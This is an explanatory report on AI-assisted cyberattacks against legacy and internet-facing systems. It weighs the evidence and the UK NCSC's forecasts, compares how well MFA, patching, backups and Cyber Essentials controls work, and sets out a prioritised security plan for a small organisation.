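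Somebody must have noticed the attacks that the NCSC calls noisy and easy to detect. Even so, the description implies that such attacks leave signs a monitoring team could see.

The NCSC also judges that good practice would have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen, and the FortiGate intruder's failures support this. But the NCSC can identify the measure that would have stopped a break-in after it happens, whereas an owner has to get every such measure right beforehand. If an organisation has 50 systems on the internet, each with an independent 98% chance of being properly secured, there is a 64% chance that at least one has a gap. Assuming they recognise every gap, a person with time to check only five systems, chosen at random, would have about a 10% chance of finding one, while an AI agent that checks all 50 would have a 64% chance.

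Attacks can therefore rise sharply even though every one was preventable. In this example, the owner's standards have not changed, but the intruder has become more thorough, which is one of the advantages the NCSC attributes to the frameworks.

### Selective reporting, vendors' interests and the missing comparison

The best evidence of AI use has come from intruders' mistakes, such as the open server that Amazon found and the device that Sophos recovered. Confirmed cases therefore probably overrepresent careless intruders, and Amazon's description of an unskilled intruder who gives up easily may not apply to AI-assisted intruders in general.

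Victims can also keep attacks quiet, and failed attacks are especially unlikely to become public. The published cases therefore include few in which an AI agent tried and failed to enter an old system, although such cases would show which protections work.

Security companies produce much of the evidence, and many of them sell protection against the attacks they describe. AWS's account of the FortiGate campaign ends with a list of its own monitoring products. Hadrian's page about the campaign advertises a webinar on ARTEX. Zafar also cites Hadrian's finding that 70% of intrusions begin at edge devices and other exposed services, while Verizon and Mandiant each attribute about a third of break-ins to exploited flaws of any kind. These are different measures, since an intruder can also enter an edge device with a stolen password, but Hadrian's business is checking exposed systems, so it benefits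 from the higher figure.

Such interests give more reason to doubt the companies' forecasts and general claims than their specific observations. AWS gave dates, counts and a description of its findings, and it reported that ordinary patches and closed connections had stopped the intruder. A legacy system's owner can act on that finding without buying anything from Amazon.

Reports that seem to confirm one another may also share a source. The FBI's November notice credits many of its main figures to outside researchers, and both the three-hour figure and the number of ConnectWise customers come from a single outside report. News outlets then repeated the figures as the FBI's, so neither the notice nor the news stories add independent evidence for them.

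The main thing missing from the evidence is a comparison with similar attacks that did not involve AI. Researchers could make one by setting up identical decoy networks and recording how far scripted and AI-directed intruders got in each. They could also count how many FortiGate devices other intruders entered through exposed management pages in the months before January 2026. Until someone makes such a comparison, nobody can say how many of the 600 devices the intruder would have entered without AI.

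The total number of devices may also be a poor measure of AI's effect. Suppose that, without AI, the intruder would have guessed the passwords of 500 firewalls but could have taken over only five of the networks behind them, and that with AI the figures were 600 and 50. AI would have increased the number of devices by a fifth and the number of networks taken over tenfold. Amazon has published the number of devices but not the number of networks taken over, saying only that the intruder took over "multiple" organisations' directories.

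## What security agencies forecast, and how the forecasts fared

An owner who needs three years to replace an old controller has to judge what attackers will be able to do by then, and forecasts from security agencies are one of the few guides. The agencies rely partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders cannot fully check their reasoning, though they can see whether the predictions came true.

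### How the NCSC expresses likelihood

People disagree about how probable "likely" is, so the NCSC ties such words to fixed ranges on a scale that UK intelligence analysts use. The government guide *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* sets out the full scale. These terms matter for the forecasts below:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% |
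| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | About 55–75% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% or more |

An "unlikely" event should still happen about three times in ten, so one such event does not prove the forecaster wrong.

Under the guide, analysts give a probability and separately rate their confidence, which reflects how sound the basis for the judgement is. The NCSC's 2024 and 2025 assessments contain probabilities but no confidence ratings, so readers cannot tell whether a "likely" rests on plentiful intelligence or very little.

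### The assessments of 2024 and 2025

In January 2024 the NCSC published its first forecast on the subject, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It judged that over the next two years AI would almost certainly increase the number of attacks and the harm they did, mainly by improving methods attackers already used. It thought more advanced uses unlikely before 2025.

The NCSC also estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers, from well-resourced states to novices, with each of five tasks. It expected AI to help novices most, with phishing and similar deception. For lateral movement, which means spreading from the first machine an intruder controls to others on the same network, it expected AI to give novices no help and the other two groups very little.

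In May 2025, the second assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, said it was almost certain that a "digital divide" would open between systems that kept pace with AI-assisted attackers and a large proportion that did not. The agency reasoned that AI would also help defenders, but that there was only a remote chance of everyone having it for cyber defence by 2027. It was also almost certain that AI would make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, leading to more attacks on unpatched systems. It was particularly concerned about poorly secured OT.

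The table compares the main predictions with public evidence up to early December 2026. "Early" means that a predicted development happened sooner than the NCSC expected. None has clearly happened later than expected.

| Date | Prediction | Term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI increases the number and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Probably borne out |
| 2024 | More advanced uses appear before 2025 | Unlikely | Borne out: none known |
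| 2024 | AI gives novices no help with lateral movement for two years | None given | Help came early, near the end of the period |
| 2025 | AI improves existing methods and does not create new ones, to 2027 | Highly likely | Borne out so far |
| 2025 | AI helps attackers exploit known flaws, so attacks on unpatched systems increase by 2027 | Almost certain | Help borne out; increase not yet testable |
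| 2025 | A divide opens between systems by 2027 | Almost certain | Probably borne out |
| 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks appear by 2027 | Unlikely | Early in tests; not yet testable in real attacks |
| 2025 | Critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences do not improve fast enough | Realistic possibility | Not yet testable |

The first prediction looks like the easiest to check, since the NCSC counts incidents every year. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025) gives the 2025 figures, and Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) gives those for 2026.

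| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | – | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The most serious incidents more than doubled and then fell by 61%, while reports of all kinds rose by 6%. In 2024 the NCSC had written that growth in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. This is a poor test, because too many other things affect the totals, which do not separate attacks that used AI from the rest. AI could have added 20 serious incidents in 2026 while other causes removed many more. The test would imply that AI's effect on serious incidents appeared in 2025 and vanished in 2026, just as the models were becoming much more capable.

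The evidence for the verdict of "probably borne out" is therefore weaker. The NCSC (2024) wrote in its annual review for 2024 that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, but it was judging its own forecast less than a year after making it.

The prediction about lateral movement is easier to judge. The FortiGate intruder, whose skill Amazon rated as low to medium, used AI mostly after getting past the firewall, including to plan how to reach a victim's other systems. That campaign started on 11 January 2026, two weeks before the forecast period ended. The prediction may have been right for most of the two years, but an owner who relied on it in 2026 would have underestimated what a modestly skilled intruder could do inside a network.

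Familiar methods still dominate. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the latest year began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or remote services, all of which an intruder could have used ten years ago.

Nobody has measured the digital divide that the NCSC forecast. One sign of it is the British government's use of advanced AI to look for weaknesses in its own networks. Its Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot and went on to find hundreds of potential security issues in live systems, according to Martin. Meanwhile, Verizon found that organisations in general were fully fixing a smaller share of known exploited flaws than the year before. But well-run and badly run systems have always differed, and the NCSC did not say how large a gap would count as a divide, so its forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

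The NCSC's judgement about automation was more specific, and later events have challenged it more. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy range in every run without human guidance, which is close to what the NCSC had thought unlikely before 2027. However, the model started with a connection to the network, which nobody was defending. In the known ARTEX attacks, people still chose the targets and supervised the runs. The NCSC had also expected that skilled people would have to stay involved. That expectation has held up less well, since the FBI says ARTEX requires little expertise.

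Eight overlapping predictions are too few to show how well the NCSC's percentages match actual outcomes. If events it called "almost certain" happened only 80% of the time, three independent predictions of that kind would still all come true about half the time. The agency also hedged its forecasts, assuming in 2024 that no breakthrough in transformative AI would occur and warning in 2025 that "technical surprise is likely".

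### Forecasts for 2028

The NCSC's 2026 assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends the forecast to 2028. The agency's most direct judgement about legacy systems for that date came from its chief executive, Richard Horne, in a June lecture at RUSI, a defence think tank. He said that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology at scale across critical national infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. "Likely" means a probability of 55–75%, which leaves a 25–45% chance that this will not happen.

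In its annual review, published on 3 November, the NCSC called two further developments "highly likely" by 2028: a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure that involves AI-powered malware, and routine use of AI in cyber operations by China, Russia and other states. The higher probability for ransomware makes sense because a single attack would fulfil that forecast, whereas the legacy forecast requires exploitation "at scale".

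Most of what the legacy forecast describes has arguably happened already. The October attacks on French supermarkets exploited flaws in refrigeration controllers, many of them probably past their end of support. If supermarkets count as critical infrastructure, all that is missing is proof that the attackers used AI. Investigators often cannot get that proof, so in 2028 the NCSC and its critics could disagree about whether the same attacks fulfilled the forecast. The term "AI-powered malware" raises a similar problem because it could mean malware that calls a model while it runs or ordinary malware that a model wrote, and the second kind may look like any other program.

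Owners need not wait for that argument to end before they act. Horne said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it in the year to May 2026, and had linked about 75% of them to states. State attackers care little about cost, so they were a danger before AI made attacks cheaper. The date matters more for planning, because a utility that begins a three-year replacement programme in December 2026 will still have some of its old equipment at the end of 2028.

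### The public warnings of 2026

Three prominent warnings in 2026 used none of the NCSC's fixed terms, which makes them harder to check.

The first forecast came on 22 June from the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) said that the most advanced AI models would fundamentally transform both attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies included CISA and the UK's NCSC, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. Catriona Robinson signed for New Zealand, according to New Zealand's NCSC's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026).

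The agencies' forecast is unclear about what would happen within months. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* takes them to mean that the hacking abilities of restricted models would become widely available within the year, despite the developers' efforts to hold them back. That is plausible for the models of early 2026, given AISI's estimate of how closely open-weight models follow closed ones. If the agencies meant only that attacks would change noticeably, they were right within about five months, since the NCSC was reporting more AI-assisted attacks by late November. There is less evidence of the promised transformation of defence.

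On 27 August, more than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter about a "limited window" to strengthen cyber defences. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports that the signatories saw hospitals and technology firms among the possible targets. The forecast of a "limited window" is almost impossible to test without a closing date.

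These companies sell AI models to defenders, among others. Warning that attackers will soon have powerful AI encourages people to buy AI for defence and advertises how capable the models are. But the developers also know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, and they concede in the letter that their own technology could cause serious harm. Their view deserves more weight on what the next models will be able to do than on how ready hospitals are, which they are not especially well placed to judge. Agreement among the four companies adds little, because they share the same commercial interest.

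Horne gave the third warning at the launch of the annual review, saying that the UK faced "a real prospect" of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the next few months. According to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), he attributed this to weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that AI could now find and exploit at scale. He said organisations had for decades got away with "doing tech on the cheap", and Martin reports that his examples were keeping end-of-life systems running and putting off upgrades to save money.

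"A real prospect" does not correspond to any percentage on the NCSC's scale. An "unprecedented rise" is also ambiguous, because serious incidents had just fallen to 80. A rise to 190 next year would be a larger percentage increase than the record jump of 2025, but there would still be fewer incidents than in 2025.

Security agencies don't sell products, but they compete for public money and get more blame for failing to predict an attack than for raising a false alarm. The same review announced £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across the economy. A further £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents. To its credit, the NCSC published the sharp fall in serious incidents alongside its warning.

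The agency also expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage", because they own their systems and can monitor them, change them and decide what behaviour to allow. The wholesaler has only part of that advantage with its cold-store PC, because it can isolate the PC but not repair it.

### Two statements about exploitation in November

On 3 November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, Martin reported that the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. If that is right, the earlier statement looks wrong.

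The two statements compared different things. The first compared exploitation in general with the number of flaws that people were finding and fixing, which had grown enormously. The second compared AI-assisted attacks with earlier AI-assisted attacks, using incidents that organisations had reported. Suppose that monthly discoveries tripled from 1,000 flaws to 3,000, while monthly attacks of all kinds rose from 1,000 to 1,030 and those involving AI rose from 5 to 40. AI-assisted attacks would have increased eightfold, but total attacks would have grown by only 3%, far less than discoveries.

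Timing may also account for some of the difference. Victims need time to notice, investigate and report an attack, so the NCSC probably knew more about September and October by 24 November than it had three weeks earlier. The annual review's counts could not have included the rise, because its reporting year ended on 31 August. That cutoff does not fully explain the 3 November statement, which described what experts had seen up to then.

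The later report does not confirm Horne's forecast either. He predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents of every kind, but the NCSC described a rise in only one kind and did not state its size. That rise had also begun two months before he spoke. The count for the year to August 2027 will be a better test, provided the NCSC defines its categories as it did in 2026.

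## Which basic security measures prevent break-ins

Owners of legacy systems have to decide what to fix before anyone knows whether the forecasts for 2028 are right. The NCSC judged that good practice would have prevented nearly every AI-assisted attack it knew of, but good practice covers many measures, and a small organisation cannot adopt them all at once.

Long before AI-assisted intrusion, CESG, a forerunner of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), investigated attacks on several large organisations. According to the NCSC, it found that one or more of five technical controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing. Those controls were firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and security updates. They became Cyber Essentials, a UK certification scheme that does not cover monitoring or backups.

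### What each measure stops

Attackers gain little from speed or persistence when the defender has removed a route into the system altogether. Speed helps them most against measures that require the defender to act in time, and persistence helps them most against measures that leave a small chance of success on each attempt.

| Measure | What it mainly stops | Does a faster, tireless attacker weaken it? |
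|---|---|---|
| Removing internet exposure | Finding a target | No |
| Replacing default passwords | Getting in | No, if the new ones are long and random |
| MFA or passkeys | Getting in | Passkeys hardly; other kinds somewhat |
| Fast patching | Getting in and gaining more control | Yes |
| Limited privileges | Spreading through the network | Somewhat |
| Monitoring | Progress at any stage | Yes, unless the response is fast too |
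| Tested offline backups | Lasting loss of data | No |

An AI agent can check every system it can reach, so exposing fewer systems to the internet lowers the chance that it finds a gap. In the earlier example of 50 internet-facing systems, taking 40 of them offline would cut the chance of at least one gap from 64% to 18%. NCSC New Zealand calls reducing internet exposure one of the most effective ways to reduce the number of exploits aimed at an organisation, especially for administrators' login pages, legacy systems and OT. It does not stop intruders who deceive staff or come in through a supplier.

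Replacing a factory password, which an intruder can guess on the first try, with a long random one makes guessing impractical. A random 12-character password of letters and digits has about 3 × 10²¹ possible values, so an intruder making 1,000 guesses a second would need about 100 billion years to try them all.

An October campaign involving ARTEX shows the value of strong logins and a way round them. Over five days, intruders tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft logged more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, about 460 per account, and no successful ones, according to Todd, in *FBI ARTEX Alert*. The intruders then used stolen credentials belonging to ConnectWise applications that customers had already approved. MFA could not stop this because no person was signing in. Microsoft records application sign-ins separately from those of users, so a team that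 watched only its users might have missed the application sign-ins.

Many attackers still depend on owners who never patched, although attackers can now sometimes exploit a new flaw within a day, before owners have patched it. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (October 2026), a joint advisory with agencies from several countries, listed eight flaws that one group of intruders was using. The newest had a 2023 catalogue number and the oldest dated from 2014, so even an owner who took a year to install each fix would have been ahead of that group.

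A patch does not cancel a stolen password. Jones (2026) reported in *FBI warns that FortiBleed credential-harvesting attacks are locking out firewall users* that, in the FortiBleed campaign, a criminal who sells access to networks collected logins for FortiGate firewalls and worked with several ransomware groups. Owners of those firewalls had to change their passwords as well as update the software.

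A thorough attacker can more easily get around limits on what each account may do. The FBI reports that intruders using ARTEX listed more than 110,000 entries in victims' directories of users and computers, far more than a person would read. If one forgotten account has too many rights, an AI agent is likely to find it. The FBI also reports that protective software on individual computers blocked attempts to reach the servers that control the directory. The intruders had looked for Windows machines without that software, so an owner should check that it covers every machine that can run it.

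Fast attacks weaken monitoring more than any other measure. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) cites industry data in which 46% of organisations detected attacks only after intruders had taken over the targeted accounts, and another 27% detected them even later. Those organisations would struggle to stop an intruder who needs less than three hours to gain privileged access.

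Working faster does not help an intruder reach a backup that is inaccessible over the network. According to Cohesity, which sells backup products, the FBI recommends keeping backups offline and unalterable, and regularly testing that they can be restored. Backups limit the harm from encrypted or deleted files, but they cannot retrieve data an intruder has already copied.

### How much MFA reduces account takeovers

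The best-known figure for MFA comes from *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft study of business accounts on the company's login service, then called Azure Active Directory. The researchers could not just count reported takeovers, because many victims change their password and tell nobody.

Specialists instead examined the records of a sample of accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022, and decided whether an intruder had got into each one. The team then drew a random sample of all accounts to estimate what share of takeovers the specialists had seen, and scaled up the number of confirmed cases accordingly. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate drug use, which people also under-report.

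| | Accounts with MFA | Accounts without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers that specialists confirmed | 1,525 | 15,195 |
| Estimated takeovers in total | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Estimated share of accounts taken over | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

Dividing the first rate by the second and subtracting the result from one gives a reduction of 99.22%. That figure depends heavily on how the team scaled up the confirmed cases, which it multiplied by about 39 for accounts with MFA and by about 466 for accounts without it. If the specialists had seen the same share of takeovers in both groups, the reduction would be about 91%. That would still be large, but the takeover rate among MFA users, relative to everyone else's, would be roughly twelve times what the 99.22% figure implies.

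Meyer and colleagues also looked at accounts whose passwords had leaked. Attackers had used the correct password on 7,861 accounts with MFA, and MFA stopped 98.6% of the attacks. This result is easier to trust because a user's care in choosing a password makes no difference once the attacker has it.

The type of MFA also mattered. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66% of cases, while Microsoft's authenticator app failed in just under 1%. The study did not measure passkeys, so the case for them rests mainly on how they work. A passkey is a secret key on a phone, computer or security device, and it works only with the genuine site. A fake login page can collect a code from a text message or an app, but nothing useful from a passkey.

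Even a small MFA failure rate matters when an attacker can make many attempts. The FortiBleed thieves took 86,644 credentials, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *FBI Warns FortiBleed Still Active After Stealing 86,644 Fortinet Credentials*. If MFA had protected every one of those logins and failed as often as in Microsoft's sample, about 1,250 would still have let an intruder in.

Some systems complete a login when the user taps "approve" on a phone prompt, so an intruder can also get in by sending prompts until someone approves one. *Analyzing Multi-Factor Authentication Through Cryptographic Security Properties* (2026) cites research in which attackers manipulated users into approving malicious logins. If staff wrongly approve one prompt in 1,000, an intruder who sends 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of getting in. Passkeys prevent this because the user has no remote login to approve.

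AI could also change the mix of attacks. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study in which login checks, including MFA, stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of mass phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. If AI makes targeted attacks nearly as cheap as mass ones, overall protection could fall towards 76%, even if MFA works as well as before. All these measurements predate the current frameworks, and nobody has published a comparable study of attacks by AI agents.

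### Tests and claims data for Cyber Essentials

In the Lancaster University report *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness*, Such, Vidler and colleagues (2015) assessed whether the five Cyber Essentials controls together would protect an organisation against each of 200 flaws added to the CVE list in 2013 and 2014. Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, report that the controls mitigated 131 of the flaws, or about two-thirds.

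People often quote a figure of 99% from the same study, but it covers only flaws that an attacker can use from the internet, and it may include flaws that the controls only partly mitigated. Either way, it does not mean that 99% of attacks fail, because it is a percentage of flaws, and attackers use a few flaws far more than the rest.

*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the work, concludes that the controls work well against remote attacks that use "commodity-level tools", which anyone can obtain. Many AI-assisted attacks still fit that description, since the NCSC found that the frameworks' tools gave intruders no new capability. The description fits less well when a model builds its own tools, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on AISI's hardened range.

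The Lancaster team assumed that an organisation had the controls in place and working. Insurance claims can give some idea of what happens in practice, where people forget things. Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials* reports insurers' research in which organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls were 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than those without them.

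A break-in does not always lead to an insurance claim, because a firm may miss it, pay for a small one itself, or have good enough backups that it doesn't need to claim. The 92% figure also covers all five controls together, so an owner can't use it to decide whether to spend the next £1,000 on replacing an old firewall or on better logins.

### Careful organisations and the effect of a control

The larger problem with the claims figure is that organisations choose whether to adopt Cyber Essentials. Those that do are probably more careful in other ways. They may hire better staff, train them more often and replace equipment sooner, and any of these could reduce claims.

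This confounding can produce a large difference even when a certificate does nothing. Suppose that 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms have a serious incident each year, whether or not they are certified. Suppose also that 90% of certified firms are careful, but only 20% of uncertified firms are. Then 1.9% of certified firms and 8.2% of uncertified firms will have a serious incident each year, so certification will appear to cut the risk by 77%.

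A simple comparison can also understate how well the controls work. Firms that hold valuable data, or that have just suffered an attack, have more reason to adopt controls and may also attract more intruders.

Studies can reduce the problem by examining cases where users did not choose the security measure themselves. In 2021 Google switched on two-step verification for 150 million accounts, and the risk of compromise fell by at least 50%, according to *Simple But Not Secure* (2024). The users' own caution therefore explains less of this result than it would in Microsoft's comparison.

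The gap between Google's 50% and Microsoft's 99% suggests that an organisation switching on MFA for everyone should not count on a hundredfold improvement. Confounding may not be the reason for the gap, because Google's figure is a minimum, it covers consumers instead of businesses, and Google already challenged suspicious logins on accounts without two-step verification.

In a similar case, a British wealth management company asked its more than 2,800 independent partner firms to certify to Cyber Essentials Plus, the version of Cyber Essentials in which an assessor tests the systems. Security incidents then fell by about 80%, according to the NCSC. Careless firms had to take part along with careful ones, so this is better evidence than the claims comparison. But the NCSC, which promotes the scheme, gives no figures for similar firms that did not certify. If the company acted after an unusually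 bad year, some of the fall would have happened anyway.

The company could have learned more by choosing half of the firms at random to certify six months before the rest. Both halves would have contained the same mix of careful and careless firms and faced the same attackers over the same months. An insurer or government department that plans to require a control could still do this at little extra cost.

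The existing studies have different weaknesses but agree that MFA and the Cyber Essentials controls prevent a substantial share of ordinary attacks. MFA costs little compared with a break-in, so an owner can act on this evidence without knowing whether MFA prevents 50% or 99% of those attacks.

### What the agencies advised in late 2026

Three agencies published advice on AI-assisted attacks within a week. CISA issued an alert on agentic frameworks on 30 November, and the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on 1 December. The FBI began a campaign called Countershift on 30 November and followed it with a notice on 5 December. *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Countershift runs until 1 March and is open to both small businesses and large companies.

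According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advises organisations to first remove internet access from everything that doesn't need it, then take legacy systems offline, and finally strengthen the rest of the network with passkeys, tested backups and a rehearsed response. If they cannot scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, the NCSC says they should plan to replace or remove it and meanwhile assume that an intruder may already be inside.

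The agency also thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, particularly those that don't meet Cyber Essentials or a more demanding government framework. It says a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date. An owner who once accepted the risk of an old server should therefore reconsider that decision.

The agencies agree on most of the measures but differ in emphasis:

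| | NCSC | CISA | FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to start | The internet-facing edge | All its listed actions, immediately | Faults on the paths to critical systems |
| Patching | Edge systems within hours | Promptly, highest risk first | Check updates first and be ready to remove them |
| Logins | Passkeys, or MFA where they won't work | MFA that resists phishing | Short-lived credentials for software too |
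| Containing an attack | Be able to isolate and recover systems | Named people take pre-approved steps | Core steps run automatically |

The FBI's starting point makes sense because AI-assisted intruders combine minor faults, which a list sorted by severity would leave until last. But it requires someone who knows the network well enough to trace the paths to its critical systems. A small organisation can follow the NCSC's order more easily because it can list its internet-facing systems without that knowledge.

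The FBI and CISA also differ on containment, and this difference is harder to settle. The FBI's December notice recommends automatically cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected systems, with staff review afterwards. CISA wants designated staff to take steps that they have approved and tested in advance. Automation is better suited to an attack at 2 a.m., but a false alarm could cut off an essential system.

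Brett Leatherman, who leads the FBI's cyber division, says organisations should decide beforehand which protections can take effect automatically and who can approve a response that might interrupt an essential service (Constantin, 2026, *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*). For example, a charity could let software lock a suspicious email account automatically, but require a phone call before it disconnects the emergency repairs line.

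Small organisations may have nobody to take that call. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos described a worker at a small water utility getting an alert at 2 a.m. and having to work out what to disconnect without stopping the water. Thomas wants the government to pay for round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, another security company, proposed the same thing. Both companies could gain from this spending, but they don't need to exaggerate the problem, since few organisations of that size can staff a night shift.

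CISA's alert does not mention backups, perhaps because it concentrates on detecting and stopping frameworks. An organisation that used the alert as its only checklist could therefore be unable to recover. The FBI's earlier campaign, Operation Winter SHIELD, covered backups and added the longer-term task of retiring end-of-life technology on a defined schedule, as the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) noted.

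### Patching quickly without breaking services

The NCSC wants owners to patch edge systems "within hours (rather than days)", while the FBI wants them to check updates before installing them. The FBI worries that attackers hide malicious code in updates from trusted companies, according to *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace* (gHale, 2026). Updates can also break things by accident. For example, a firewall that restarts with the wrong settings after an update may cut off every remote worker.

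Whether to test an update before installing it depends on how exposed the system is. Suppose a break-in would cost a firm $50,000, and an unpatched firewall has a one in 500 chance of letting an intruder in each day. Waiting then costs $100 a day on average. If one update in 50 breaks something and causes $2,000 of disruption, installing an update costs $40 on average. A day of testing that halved the risk of disruption would save $20 and cost $100, so the firm should install the update at once.

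For a server that can't be reached from the internet, the daily chance of a break-in might be one in 50,000. Waiting a day then costs $1, while testing still saves $20, so the firm should test first, as long as the wait doesn't grow from one day to six weeks.

A day of testing would be worthwhile even for the firewall if a failed update would cause $50,000 of disruption, as it might at a cold store or a clinic, because the testing would then save $500 on average. The owner can reduce the danger by switching off the vulnerable service until the test is done. CISA similarly advises owners to consider removing a system they cannot patch promptly.

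Fast patching is safer if the technician saves the device's settings first, updates one device before the others, chooses a quiet hour and finds out in advance how to return to the old version. The old version still has the flaw, so if the technician returns to it, the service should stay off the internet until a working fix arrives. Few small organisations can inspect an update for hidden malicious code, but updating a few machines first can at least limit the damage from a bad update.

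Owners have less and less time to examine each fix. Martin quotes Horne as saying that major technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. An owner usually has to accept or refuse such an update as a whole, so refusing it because of one troublesome change leaves all the other flaws unfixed. An organisation with three edge devices can update each one carefully and still finish within hours, which is another reason to reduce the number of edge devices before trying to patch them faster.

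### One week in a 50-person organisation

A hypothetical housing charity has 50 staff, one IT technician, and a budget of 40 working hours and £1,500. Its firewall's management page is open to the internet, and so is an unsupported server that once took repair bookings. The entrance camera still has its factory password. Staff log in to email and the VPN with only a password, and the backups are on a network drive that any administrator can erase.

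| Order | Task | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List what the internet can reach, close the management page and take the old server offline | 6 |
| 2 | Copy the backups to a disk and unplug it | 2 |
| 3 | Update the firewall and VPN | 4 |
| 4 | Replace factory, shared and stored passwords | 5 |
| 5 | Set up passkeys or MFA, starting with administrators and remote access | 12 |
| 6 | Remove administrator rights that people don't need | 4 |
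| 7 | Restore some files from the backup as a test | 4 |
| 8 | Send security alerts to a phone and agree who may disconnect what | 3 |

The technician reduces exposure first because closing a page to the internet takes minutes, costs nothing and protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. Before taking the old server offline, the technician should check whether anyone still uses it and save its logs. If the logs contain a stranger's login, the charity should get help with the intrusion before doing anything that might destroy evidence.

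The backup comes before the updates because an update might go wrong. It also protects the charity if an intruder breaks in midweek. The full restore test can wait until later in the week, once the most urgent security gaps are closed, but it still needs to be done because many organisations discover that a backup is incomplete only when they need it.

The next step after updating the firewall is to change passwords, because a firewall can store logins for other systems, as the FortiGate intruder found. Anyone who stole those logins before the update could still use them afterwards. Changing the passwords first would risk exposing the new ones through the flaw that the update fixes.

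MFA takes the most time because it involves everybody. At ten minutes each, 50 people need more than eight hours. The technician should also expect failed logins after the switch. *Analyzing Multi-Factor Authentication Through Cryptographic Security Properties* cites a study of universities in which more than one login attempt in 20 failed. At that rate, 50 people logging in twice a day would have about five failures daily. Starting with administrators and remote access protects the riskiest accounts first and lets the technician learn to handle lockouts before they affect the whole office.

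Most of these tasks take time but no money. The charity could spend its £1,500 on a backup disk, security keys for administrators and a few hours of outside help with the firewall. It should not spend the money on an AI security product this week. Such a product might detect an intruder, but it would leave the management page open and the camera's password unchanged.

After the week, the charity will still have nobody watching at night. If no one works between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., the technician can set the VPN to refuse connections during those hours, which removes a third of the time in which an intruder could use a stolen login. An intruder could still exploit a flaw in the VPN device, because it would stay online. A charity with an overnight emergency team would have to keep the VPN open, so a shared monitoring service would be the next thing to pay for.

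## Protecting systems that cannot be patched or soon replaced

The housing charity could take its old booking server offline because nobody needed it any more, but many owners still depend on the system they would like to switch off. A water company has to keep pumping whether or not its controller has a patch, and a hospital with one scanner will probably keep using it after the maker ends support. These owners have to protect the old system until they can replace it, which may take years.

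### How much legacy technology governments run

The estimate that 28% of the UK public sector's IT estate is legacy technology comes from the *State of digital government review* (2025) by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. However, the figure describes central government, and it is an average of survey answers that ranged from 10% to 60%. Answers ranged from about 10% to 70% for police forces and from about 10% to 50% for NHS trusts. Around 15% of respondents could not estimate the size of their legacy estate.

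The trend is uncertain too. The review's summary says the legacy share rose from 26% in 2023, but its main text says the number of legacy systems rose by 26%. If both figures describe the same systems, the total number of systems must have grown by about 17% in a year. That seems unlikely, so one figure may be a mistake, or they may come from different data.

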